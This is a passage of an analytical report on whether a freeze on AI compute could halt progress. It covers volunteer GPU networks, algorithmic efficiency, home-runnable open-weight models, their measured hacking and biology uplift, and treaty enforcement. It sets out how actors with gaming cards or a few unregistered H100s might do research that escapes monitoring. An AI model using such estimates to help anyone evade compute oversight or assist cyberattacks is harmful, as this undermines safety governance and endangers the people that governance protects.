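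The compute used per paper also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used negligible compute. Barnett calculates that if this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A compute limit that would have done little to slow research in 2019 could therefore slow it substantially in 2028.

Volunteers would be better at this kind of work than at training one large model. Experiments on small models are separate jobs, so each card can run its own without waiting for the others, as in Folding@home. In the middle case of 100,000 cards lent for 100 nights, each card would contribute about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP, more than all the experiments in the Transformer paper used. The whole network could run about 145,000 sets of experiments the size of that paper's. If an innovation in 2028 takes as much compute as Barnett projects, the same network could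 supply enough for about six, and each would need models too large for one card.

### Methods that pay off only in large runs

Barnett's count treats all innovations as equal, although a few matter much more than the rest. The MIT study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to identify which ones produced the past decade's gains. Small models were trained with and without particular features to measure how much more compute they needed without each one. Most features saved less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate savings. Improvements partly do the same job, so adding another one saves less compute than its own test suggests.

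The older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The MIT researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as Transformers to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend from these models, which had at most 29 million parameters, gives a factor of about 77 at 2017 training budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes 91 as the factor for 2017, apparently from an earlier version of the study.

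If this is right, part of what looks like steady progress in methods is really growth in compute. A company that trains larger Transformers every year widens their advantage over LSTMs without inventing anything. If a freeze held all training runs at one size, that advantage would stay where it was, and only new discoveries could add to it. The MIT study concludes that limits on compute, including those from regulation, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, it estimates a gain of perhaps 20-fold over roughly a decade, or about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need more than 20 years of progress to match Grok 4. This is a pessimistic bound, since such a run is a hundred million times larger than the ones behind the estimate, and the study leaves out post-training and most improvements in data.

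Small experiments could also miss the best ideas. The study warns that a method might do little for a small model, or even make it worse, and still be a large improvement at scale. The Transformer's advantage, however, could be detected without a data center, because it was already several times better than the LSTM in a run that a gaming card could finish in minutes.

A better example is how developers divided compute between model size and training text. Around 2020 they followed a rule from OpenAI that put too much compute into model size, and Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected it in 2022. The original rule was wrong partly because OpenAI's test models were small, and the error had little effect until models grew. The MIT researchers estimate that correcting it saved a factor of 3.7 in compute at 2023 budgets. But other causes, such as leaving some parameters out of the count,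 had nothing to do with scale, and careful researchers with small machines could have found them.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls methods of this kind compute-dependent. He and colleagues at the University of Chicago reviewed the published record and tested several methods on a 165-million-parameter model. Three improvements that work at every scale, two of which are part of most modern Transformers, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Josephson reaches a stronger conclusion about compute-dependent methods, guessing that they account for about 99 percent of the historical gain, mostly through the Transformer and its derivatives.

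Josephson's evidence on whether frozen hardware stops progress is less clear. American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips, but its final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took only 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Better methods made up for much of the difference, though Josephson notes that the most useful of them work best at large scale. DeepSeek's run was still equivalent to about two months on 2,000 data-center chips, so the company was short of computing power only in comparison with its American rivals.

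Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He points out that progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford experiments at full scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Davidson could therefore be right about companies, while volunteers during a freeze would still struggle to run even small experiments. A hundred H100s have the speed of about 470 RTX 5090s, so a project with one card per home would have to link about 470 homes for a single test.

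Better training data may be easier to develop on consumer hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress might be improvement in data. The MIT study describes a comparison of training datasets that used runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, and the newest was claimed to be 10 times better. The smallest of these runs would take one RTX 5090 about a month. Volunteers could divide the work of filtering and testing text, although the best filters now rely on large models.

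### Whether more researchers can replace compute

Economists frame the question using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, extra researchers are no use without more compute, just as extra drivers are no use without more cars. If σ is above 1, more or better researchers can largely make up for missing compute, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully.

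Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research. Their model of progress is:

growth in algorithm quality = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the current quality of algorithms, K is research compute and L is research labor. F combines K and L into research effort, and σ sets how easily one can replace the other. The exponent φ shows whether new ideas get easier or harder to find, and λ accounts for the effort wasted when many people work at once.

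One study covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 company-years of data. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the companies responded by buying much more of it per employee. The size of that response implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means compute and labor are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that a researcher needs experiments close in size to the largest current models. In that version, K is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

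The data don't show which of these is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they admit it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The choice matters a great deal for volunteers. Averaged over the day, the middle-case network is as fast as about 3,300 H100s, or roughly 1/200 the speed of Amazon's site for Anthropic. The table shows how much research effort would remain if researchers kept working with much less compute. Its figures are based on Whitfill and Wu's formula for F, with compute and labor given equal weight at the start.

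| | Compute cut 100-fold | Compute cut 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes (σ = 2.58) | 35% | 33% |
| Middle case (σ = 1) | 10% | 3% |
| No substitution (σ = 0) | 1% | 0.1% |

The first row can't hold for cuts this deep, because it implies that research would continue at a third of its old speed with no computers at all. The companies had more compute every year between 2014 and 2024, so their choices are weak evidence of what would happen if they lost nearly all of it. Similarly, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that estimates of how much progress research effort produces may credit researchers with gains that depended on hardware, since the estimates come from years when compute grew fast. It also lists ways around a shortage, including better extrapolation from small tests, software that runs experiments with less compute, and a shift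 to approaches that need less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which models how AI could take over research work, leaves out experiment compute but acknowledges that it might be a bottleneck.

If AI research depends on experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, a law limiting new models to 10^25 FLOP would also reduce the size of the experiments researchers needed. A company that kept its research computers could run 50 times as many full-size tests as when the largest run was 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By this logic, a cap could speed up research at the permitted scale, and volunteers could use whatever the companies published.

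### A forecast with compute growth stopped

After Sanders announced his moratorium in 2026, participants in an online debate tried to estimate how much it would slow AI. One guessed that hardware growth accounts for about half of algorithmic progress, perhaps a little more, and that without that growth AI would advance at about a quarter of its present speed. This follows if compute and algorithms each contribute half of overall progress, because stopping hardware growth would eliminate the compute contribution and half of the algorithmic one.

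Another participant tested the guess on the AI Futures Model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes as a way to predict when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project, which built the model, defines this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. With parameters set by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, the Automated Coder arrived in 2030 by default. When the participant stopped the growth of both training and experiment compute at the start of 2027, it arrived in 2039. The wait from the start of 2027 grew from three years to twelve, which matches the guess of a quarter.

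Most of the delay comes from a few assumptions about research:

1. Ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. A hundred times as many people writing code in parallel raises it only 2- or 3-fold.
2. Experiment compute now grows about 3-fold a year and research staff about 2-fold, and both rates slow by 2030. Compute therefore supplies about 70 percent of the yearly growth in research effort.
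3. If compute stops growing, research effort grows at about 30 percent of its former rate. Progress in methods doesn't slow at once, because the machines already installed still work, but it falls further behind every year. Over the first twelve years it averages about half its normal speed.
4. Training runs also stop growing, which roughly doubles the slowdown.

The length of the delay depends heavily on when growth stops. When growth stopped at the start of 2029 instead, the Automated Coder arrived in March 2031, only about a year late. The arrival date without a stop is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project's update in early 2026 moved Kokotajlo's own median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the milestone is that close, a stop in 2027 would probably delay it by much less than nine years.

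In this run, growth stops but every existing machine keeps working. It therefore describes a worldwide construction moratorium, though it overstates the compute that would remain because it assumes chips never wear out. Under a chip treaty, researchers outside the monitored facilities would also lose the existing machines. In the model, each tenfold cut in experiment compute reduces research effort 2.5-fold, so a 100-fold cut would leave roughly 16 percent of research effort and a 1,000-fold cut roughly 6 percent. But this rule comes from interviews and surveys about modest changes, and nobody knows whether it holds for cuts this large.

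Other participants thought a shortage of chips would change how researchers work. Companies with plenty of chips rationally use more of them to save time, even when they could learn as much from a smaller, cleverer experiment. Barnett also expects scarcity to push researchers towards methods that take little compute to discover and are useful for small models, which are the methods volunteers need.

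### AI agents as researchers on home hardware

The shortage of researchers in a banned field might matter less if AI could do the research. In Whitfill and Wu's model, total research labor is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies the available compute can run. A company with a large data center could therefore have a huge workforce. In a household, any graphics card running an AI researcher would be unavailable for experiments. If compute and labor are poor substitutes, a home network would soon have more ideas than it could test. In the AI Futures Model, even unlimited coding labor raises research effort at most 15-fold when experiment compute stays fixed.

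AI systems have already found ways to make AI training more efficient. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and revise programs. It found a change that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. About 230 such gains would make training ten times as efficient if they compounded fully. An agent running at home could look for similar improvements, since a program can measure them automatically. However, AlphaEvolve's discovery came from a company with enormous amounts of compute, and a 1 percent gain is hard to tell from chance without many repeated tests.

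The quality of the agents is also an obstacle. The best models belong to companies that don't publish them, and the largest open-weight models don't fit on one gaming card. Models small enough to fit can write experiment code but would probably be worse at choosing experiments. This obstacle shrinks each year as small models improve.

In explaining its treaty draft, MIRI said AI could plausibly carry out frontier research on its own within a couple of years, and noted OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such a model were widely available before a treaty took effect, research would no longer need teams of experts, the people inspectors would know to watch.

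### Rules against research

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would limit chips and also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to enforce. Inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Developers in the monitored data centers could train only with methods that existed before the treaty, and inspectors would treat any newer algorithm as a violation.

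These checks would work best against organizations, because a company has employees who can report it and customers who would see its products. Someone testing a new optimizer on their own gaming card has neither. MIRI acknowledges that it is gambling that secret research after the treaty begins won't make superintelligence possible with 10^22 FLOP, the most that anyone could use without approval. A commenter on MIRI's explanation thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which one RTX 5090 at 20 percent efficiency could do in four weeks. The commenter argued that a treaty should be designed so that governments never have to enforce a limit that low.

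The participants in the 2026 debate disagreed about whether a ban would need to reach individuals. One was about 85 percent confident that ending industrial-scale investment would be enough, because independent researchers wouldn't reach dangerous systems any time soon on their own. That participant compared AI with nuclear weapons, where rules and social stigma together have discouraged people from looking for cheaper designs. Others answered that many people would want to improve AI as a hobby, whereas few want to improve nuclear weapons. One estimated that within 10 to 15 years, clusters too small to count as data centers could train models better than today's best unless governments also stopped research on methods.

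The nuclear comparison also shows how hard it is to ban the early stages of research. Another participant pointed out that laser research is legal everywhere even if it might one day make uranium enrichment cheap, and that the authorities step in only when someone starts building an enrichment system. A mathematics paper on faster learning rules could similarly be years away from any AI product. A ban would have to cover such papers to reach the most important ideas, and it would then restrict a lot of ordinary science. Published ideas would be the easiest to suppress, which would hurt volunteers most because they depend on other people's results.

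Banning published work on language models would at least stop much of the routine improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* observes that a large share of this work tunes a model to particular hardware or a particular size. Hardware keeps changing, so there is always more tuning to do, but the gains from each round are limited. With or without a ban, volunteers would have to do their own tuning for gaming cards.

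### The view that AI needs very little compute

Another argument is that today's methods are so wasteful that comparisons with data centers are irrelevant. The human brain learns to do almost everything that AI companies are aiming for on about 20 watts. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power would match it. One of his estimates, based on the number of connections between neurons, how often signals cross them and how much arithmetic each signal might be equivalent to, was 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Taking all his methods together, he thought 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10 percent chance of needing more than 10^21.

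That central figure is almost exactly the speed of one H100. Thirty years contain about 950 million seconds, so a brain working at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30. The treaty draft's limit for new models is also 10^24 FLOP. By this measure, a person learns everything they know by 30 with about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. One RTX 5090 at peak speed would need over 140 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and a hundred would need about 17 months. Carlsmith's wider range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second gives a 30-year total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

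Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might behave, argued in 2025 that human-level AI could run on very modest hardware. He doesn't expect language models to reach that level. In his view, the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses a fairly general learning method throughout, and most of what adults know comes from applying that method to their own experience. He thinks that if researchers found a similar method, they could train a capable system without anything like a modern data center. They might then need little further research to get from a first working version to one smarter than people.

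People learn from far fewer words than language models do, which makes progress without data centers more plausible. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by the age of 30. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as many. People also learn from sight and touch, but the gap suggests that much better learning methods exist. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), citing Carlsmith, says that the largest models are approaching the complexity of the brain's networks. If so, the remaining difference between the two is more likely due to how they learn than to their size.

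The main reply is that the 30-year figure leaves out evolution. A baby's brain comes with a structure, drives and learning rules that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that learning over a human lifetime took about 10^24 FLOP, and that all the nervous systems since the first animals with neurons had performed about 10^41 FLOP. All the AI chips that Epoch AI counted in December 2025 would need around 200 billion years to perform 10^41 FLOP.

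Researchers wouldn't have to repeat evolution's search, just as engineers designed aircraft without repeating the evolution of birds. The human genome is about 3 billion letters long, or 750 megabytes, so whatever it contributes to learning must fit within that size. But a short algorithm can still be very hard to find. Transformers are also simple to write down, yet researchers invented them only after decades of work on neural networks. The evolution estimate is therefore better evidence about how hard the search is than about how much hardware is needed once it succeeds.

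The method Byrnes describes doesn't exist yet, and no brain-like system has matched human abilities on hardware of any size. A household can copy a language-model recipe today and get a predictable result, but no such recipe exists for a brain-like system.

No one knows when such a discovery might happen, so it is hard to weigh in a decision about a freeze. It could come from a theorist with one computer, so even a strict chip treaty might not delay it much. One participant in the 2026 debate, who doubts that language models lead to human-level AI, worried that a ban on large-scale AI work would barely slow the underlying science while removing the products and demonstrations that would otherwise make people aware of the danger. A freeze might also move talented people from language models to this kind of research, or it might reduce the money and status that draw people into AI.

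If the discovery came during a construction moratorium, companies could run the new method on the millions of H100-equivalents they still owned, each roughly as fast as the human brain by Carlsmith's estimate. Home hardware would decide the outcome only if those machines were already idle or under inspection. In that case, a well-organized volunteer network could run a method that needed 10^24 FLOP, and a small company with 16 unregistered H100s could run one that needed 10^22.

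## What people can already run at home, and what a freeze would change

Anyone with a good gaming graphics card can download an open-weight model and run it the same day, without new research or a network of volunteers. On common tests, the best models that fit on one card do about as well as the leading companies' models did six to twelve months earlier. All of these models would stay in circulation during a data-center freeze, which could only affect how good later models become.

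### One gaming card

The estimate of six to twelve months comes from Epoch AI, which compared two groups of models in August 2025. The first was the best open-weight models small enough for Nvidia's top gaming card, which meant at most 28 billion parameters with the RTX 4090 and 40 billion once the RTX 5090 came out. The second was the best models of any size, all of them closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters private and people use the model through its service. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and measured the gap between the lines in months.

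| Measure | What it captures | Average lag of models on one card |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic exam questions | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which model's answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

In July 2025, the Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model that scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent seven months earlier.

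The limit of 40 billion parameters is lower than the 64 billion that would fill an RTX 5090 in 4-bit form, because the card also has to hold the KV cache, which stores the model's working data on the conversation so far. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for the cache, enough for 8,000 tokens, and 2 GB for other software. That leaves about 23 GB for parameters, at slightly over half a byte each. But reasoning models often write much more than 8,000 tokens. For a 20,000-token answer, the cache would grow to about 16 GB, and the largest model that fits would have roughly 25 billion parameters. The cache can be compressed, so this isn't a hard limit, but long tasks are harder to run at home than the scores suggest.

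Epoch AI also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. LM Arena, the only measure in the table without a fixed set of questions, shows the longest lag, which is consistent with such tuning. But LM Arena has its own flaws, and small models' scores on it were rising faster than frontier models' scores, at 125 points a year compared with 80.

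Epoch AI hasn't updated this estimate, judging by its list of publications in late November 2026, *Open-weight models*. The best newer evidence is Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). In April, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the firm's index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 on its medium setting, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 on low. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about eight months before Gemma 4. GPT-5 was better on its high setting, so the frontier had probably passed those scores a little earlier. That would make the lag somewhat more than eight months, which is still within Epoch AI's range.

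The small models were far worse than GPT-5 at factual knowledge. On a test that also measures how well a model avoids making things up, they scored −42 and −45, against −10 for GPT-5. Artificial Analysis attributes this to their size and doesn't expect longer reasoning to fix it. But Qwen3.5 27B did better at multi-step tasks than GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. A home user would have to run the models in compressed form, which could slightly reduce their quality.

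Practitioners' estimates can be more cautious than those based on benchmarks. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, and it was already months behind the best closed models. If he is right, home users would be nearly two years behind those models at the kind of work GLM-5.2 does well.

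### Open models of any size

People with more hardware are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models of any size trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January to late May, it found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

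That test is lenient toward open models. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in just 5 percent of the random resamplings that Epoch AI uses to estimate its errors. Requiring a higher score outright raises the lag to six months. The lag can also be estimated from the average gap, which was 8 points. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Four to seven months is therefore a fair range, but the real lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't practice on, and companies sometimes don't release their best models.

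The gap has not closed steadily. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it had averaged three months over nearly three years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, for 3 December 2026. On that date, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Home models are further behind than the largest open models mainly because home computers have less memory. In April 2026 the best closed model scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model 51 and the best model under 32 billion parameters 42. Size therefore accounts for more of the gap (9 points) than openness does (6 points). Epoch AI's estimates of the lag, four months for open models and six to twelve for home models, can't be subtracted to measure this effect properly because they used different methods and dates. The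 largest open models are far too big for a gaming computer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese summary of a study by the analyst firm RedMonk. Even in 4-bit form, its parameters would fill the memory of about 40 RTX 5090s.

A small company or a criminal group would not have this problem. The 16 H100s that the treaty draft would leave unmonitored have 1,280 GB of memory in total, enough for a model of about 2 trillion parameters at 4-bit precision. The shorter lag is therefore the relevant one for anyone with $500,000 to spend.

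### How a freeze changes the lag

The lag exists because the frontier moves forward while developers keep publishing small models that follow it. In Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, over two years the score of the best open model that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run rose from about 10 to 47 on a fixed index, while the hardware hardly changed. Home users got these gains by downloading new models that developers had trained.

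If a freeze stopped anyone from training a better model, home models would keep improving only until they caught up with the best existing ones. They trail by six to twelve months, so at their recent pace they would catch up in about that time. Progress would probably slow, though, because the developers of small models would also lose computing power, and models that run on a single graphics card might never match the best ones in factual knowledge.

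The table shows the highest level each group could reach within two years if recent lags hold. Each level is given in months of frontier progress before or after the day a freeze begins.

| | Best model anywhere | Best open model | Best model on one card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day the freeze begins | 0 | −4 to −7 | −6 to −12 |
| Two years on, if frontier training continues | +24 | +17 to +20 | +12 to +18 |
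| Two years on, if it stops everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two years on, if open releases stop too | 0 | −4 to −7 | −4 to −7 |

A construction moratorium belongs in the second row as long as companies can train better models on the chips they already have. Home users would barely notice it.

The Sanders and Casar bill probably wouldn't stop home models from improving either, unless other countries passed similar laws. Nearly all of the largest and best open models come from China, according to RedMonk's study, and an American law wouldn't bind their developers. Those developers may not need to exceed the bill's reported limit of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is just under the limit. If American companies stopped advancing, Chinese open models could match the best American models in four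 to seven months and then pass them, and versions that run on one graphics card would follow.

Only something like the chip treaty would produce the outcome in the third row, and even its limit on new models might not stop open developers entirely. Models small enough to fit on one graphics card take much less compute to train than large ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which fits on an RTX 5090, took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is under the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24, although the training run would need inspectors' approval.

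No version of the freeze would take away the models people can already run at home. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, calls the misuse of dangerous open models a "persistent and irreversible" risk in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once a model's parameters are public, people can copy and share them and run them on private machines, and anyone with some skill can remove the safeguards. A government that later decided the model was too dangerous would have to find every copy to withdraw it.

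### Stopping open releases as well

A stricter freeze could bar developers from publishing more weights. Home users would then keep the models they had already downloaded. At best, someone with one card could transfer the large open models' abilities to a smaller model, or add skills through further training, as volunteers already can. The last row of the table reflects this.

By this estimate, a ban on releases would leave home users only about four to seven months of progress behind where they would otherwise end up. Whether that matters much depends on what happened in those months. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has ever seen, in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A freeze in May 2026 would have kept those abilities out of public hands if it had included a release ban and nobody had stolen the models. Without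 the ban, developers could still have published models that caught up.

The ban would be hard to agree on. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot presented Kimi K3, the White House hinted at sanctions and at barring American companies from using Chinese models. Industry groups objected, and by that weekend 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models, @IT reports. Announcing a ban in advance would also weaken it, since people would download everything they could before the deadline.

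Open releases may become somewhat less common even without a law. RedMonk found that companies now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that they do so more for commercial reasons than for safety reviews. Meta, which used to publish its Llama models, keeps its newer Muse Spark closed. Companies that give away expensive models need another way to earn money, and a freeze that made training scarce would make each finished model more valuable to its owner.

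### Hacking

Most of the evidence on misuse concerns cyberattacks, because researchers can test a model against simulated networks and score the result. In July 2026 AISI tested two large open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, ranging from novice level to problems that usually take ten years' experience. It also got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2, in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it had fewer tests of that kind.

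Open models had narrowed the gap from the 6 to 10 months AISI found in its tests of models from 2025. Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, whose study The Decoder covered, puts the lag at 5.7 months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when frontier models have just improved sharply. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In the center's later joint evaluation with AISI, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed those closed models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. A November test by the company Vals found a smaller gap. An open DeepSeek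 model completed 73 percent of the tasks on simulated company networks, and OpenAI's restricted cyber model completed 81 percent, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report.

These tests all used models too large for one gaming card, so they show what someone with a small server, owned or rented, could do. For a household, the lag is the cyber lag plus whatever is lost by using a smaller model, which nobody has measured well. Hacking may be one of the tasks where small models lose least, because they did well on multi-step work and an attacker can look up facts. However, in a long attack the model has to keep track of everything that has already happened, which leaves less of the card's memory for the model itself.

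Home hardware would be slow but usable. An RTX 5090 can read a 27-billion-parameter model in 4-bit form from its memory about 120 times a second, so it can generate at most about 120 tokens a second for one user. AISI allowed each attempt on the simulated network 100 million tokens. Generating that many at that speed would take nine or ten days, but most of an agent's tokens are usually earlier text that it rereads, which is faster. An attempt might therefore take a few days and use a few dollars of electricity.

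AISI's simulated networks had no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results overstate what a model could do to a well-protected company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, whose safeguards interfered only occasionally. Epoch AI also reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, so installing updates promptly doesn't protect against such attacks.

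### Biology

The best evidence on biological weapons comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

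The models made no significant difference on the main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

The results showed signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they planned only after seeing the results. In that analysis, AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the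 most helpful resource.

Hong and colleagues tested closed models that no gaming card could run, but their results are still useful evidence about home models because card-sized models had roughly matched that generation's general scores by spring 2026. The card-sized models are weaker in factual knowledge, so they would probably be worse laboratory assistants than the large models, which themselves got sequences and materials wrong. A novice with one gaming card today therefore probably gains little over a novice with a search engine.

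The trial doesn't cover people with laboratory training, who might know which answers to distrust. It also doesn't cover the closed models of 2026, whose abilities will reach home cards in 2027 if the usual lag holds. Results on written tests are more worrying. By December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models were beating PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions and troubleshooting laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that such scores exaggerate what a beginner can do with the same models, but it's unclear by how much, and the gap could change as the models and their users improve.

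Home use would also be harder to notice. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had found and banned accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could do this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The developer of an open model run at home would not have seen those conversations.

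### Whether a ceiling is enough

A worldwide stop on frontier training would cap the abilities that can spread to home computers. Abilities below that cap would still spread, because spreading them takes only existing model files, graphics cards people already own and some work to make large models smaller. For someone who mainly fears a future model far more capable than today's, the cap matters most, and the slow spread of older abilities is tolerable.

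Abilities below the cap may already be dangerous. A freeze that began in early 2027 would come after the jump in hacking ability that AISI measured in April 2026, so the cap would not exclude that jump. With a lag of six to twelve months, similar ability would fit on one gaming card by about April 2027, or considerably later if Osman's forecast is a better guide. AISI cautions that open models may not reproduce the jump on the usual schedule. If they do keep to that schedule, a hospital with old software would be exposed to many more attackers, and the freeze would not protect it.

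Supporters of a freeze can answer that if the best models stopped improving, defenders' repairs would eventually catch up. At present, the lag gives companies with access to the best closed models a short time to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers have similar tools, and each new model restarts the process. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used one to investigate an attack on its own servers in July after the safeguards on closed models blocked its requests. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defense that works once can protect millions of others. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

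The supporters' answer works less well for biology, because nobody can send out an update that protects people against a new virus. If home models ever gave novices serious help, the best protection would have been a freeze that began before anyone trained such a model. Each year of delay would raise the eventual ceiling by about 14 points, well over the 8-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

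## Whether training on consumer hardware could be detected and stopped

The estimates so far assume that nobody interferes with the home computers, but governments would try to under a strict freeze. They would probably notice a large volunteer network quickly, because it can't grow without inviting strangers to join. They would hardly ever find one person training a small model on one card, but that person can't yet do much of what a freeze is meant to prevent. The harder cases are a small company with a rack of chips and a state that buys gaming cards in bulk.

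### Watching known chips, tracking new ones, finding hidden ones

The most systematic attempt to work out where enforcement would fail is the July 2026 paper by Koopmanschap and Barten. They start from the rule that any set of chips large enough to break an agreement has to be under supervision, which gives governments three tasks:

1. Watch the chips they know about. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show what a declared data center was computing. If doubts remained, inspectors could cut the power to the whole building.
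2. Track new chips from the factory to a supervised site, or halt production if tracking failed.
3. Find the existing chips that owners didn't declare when the agreement began.

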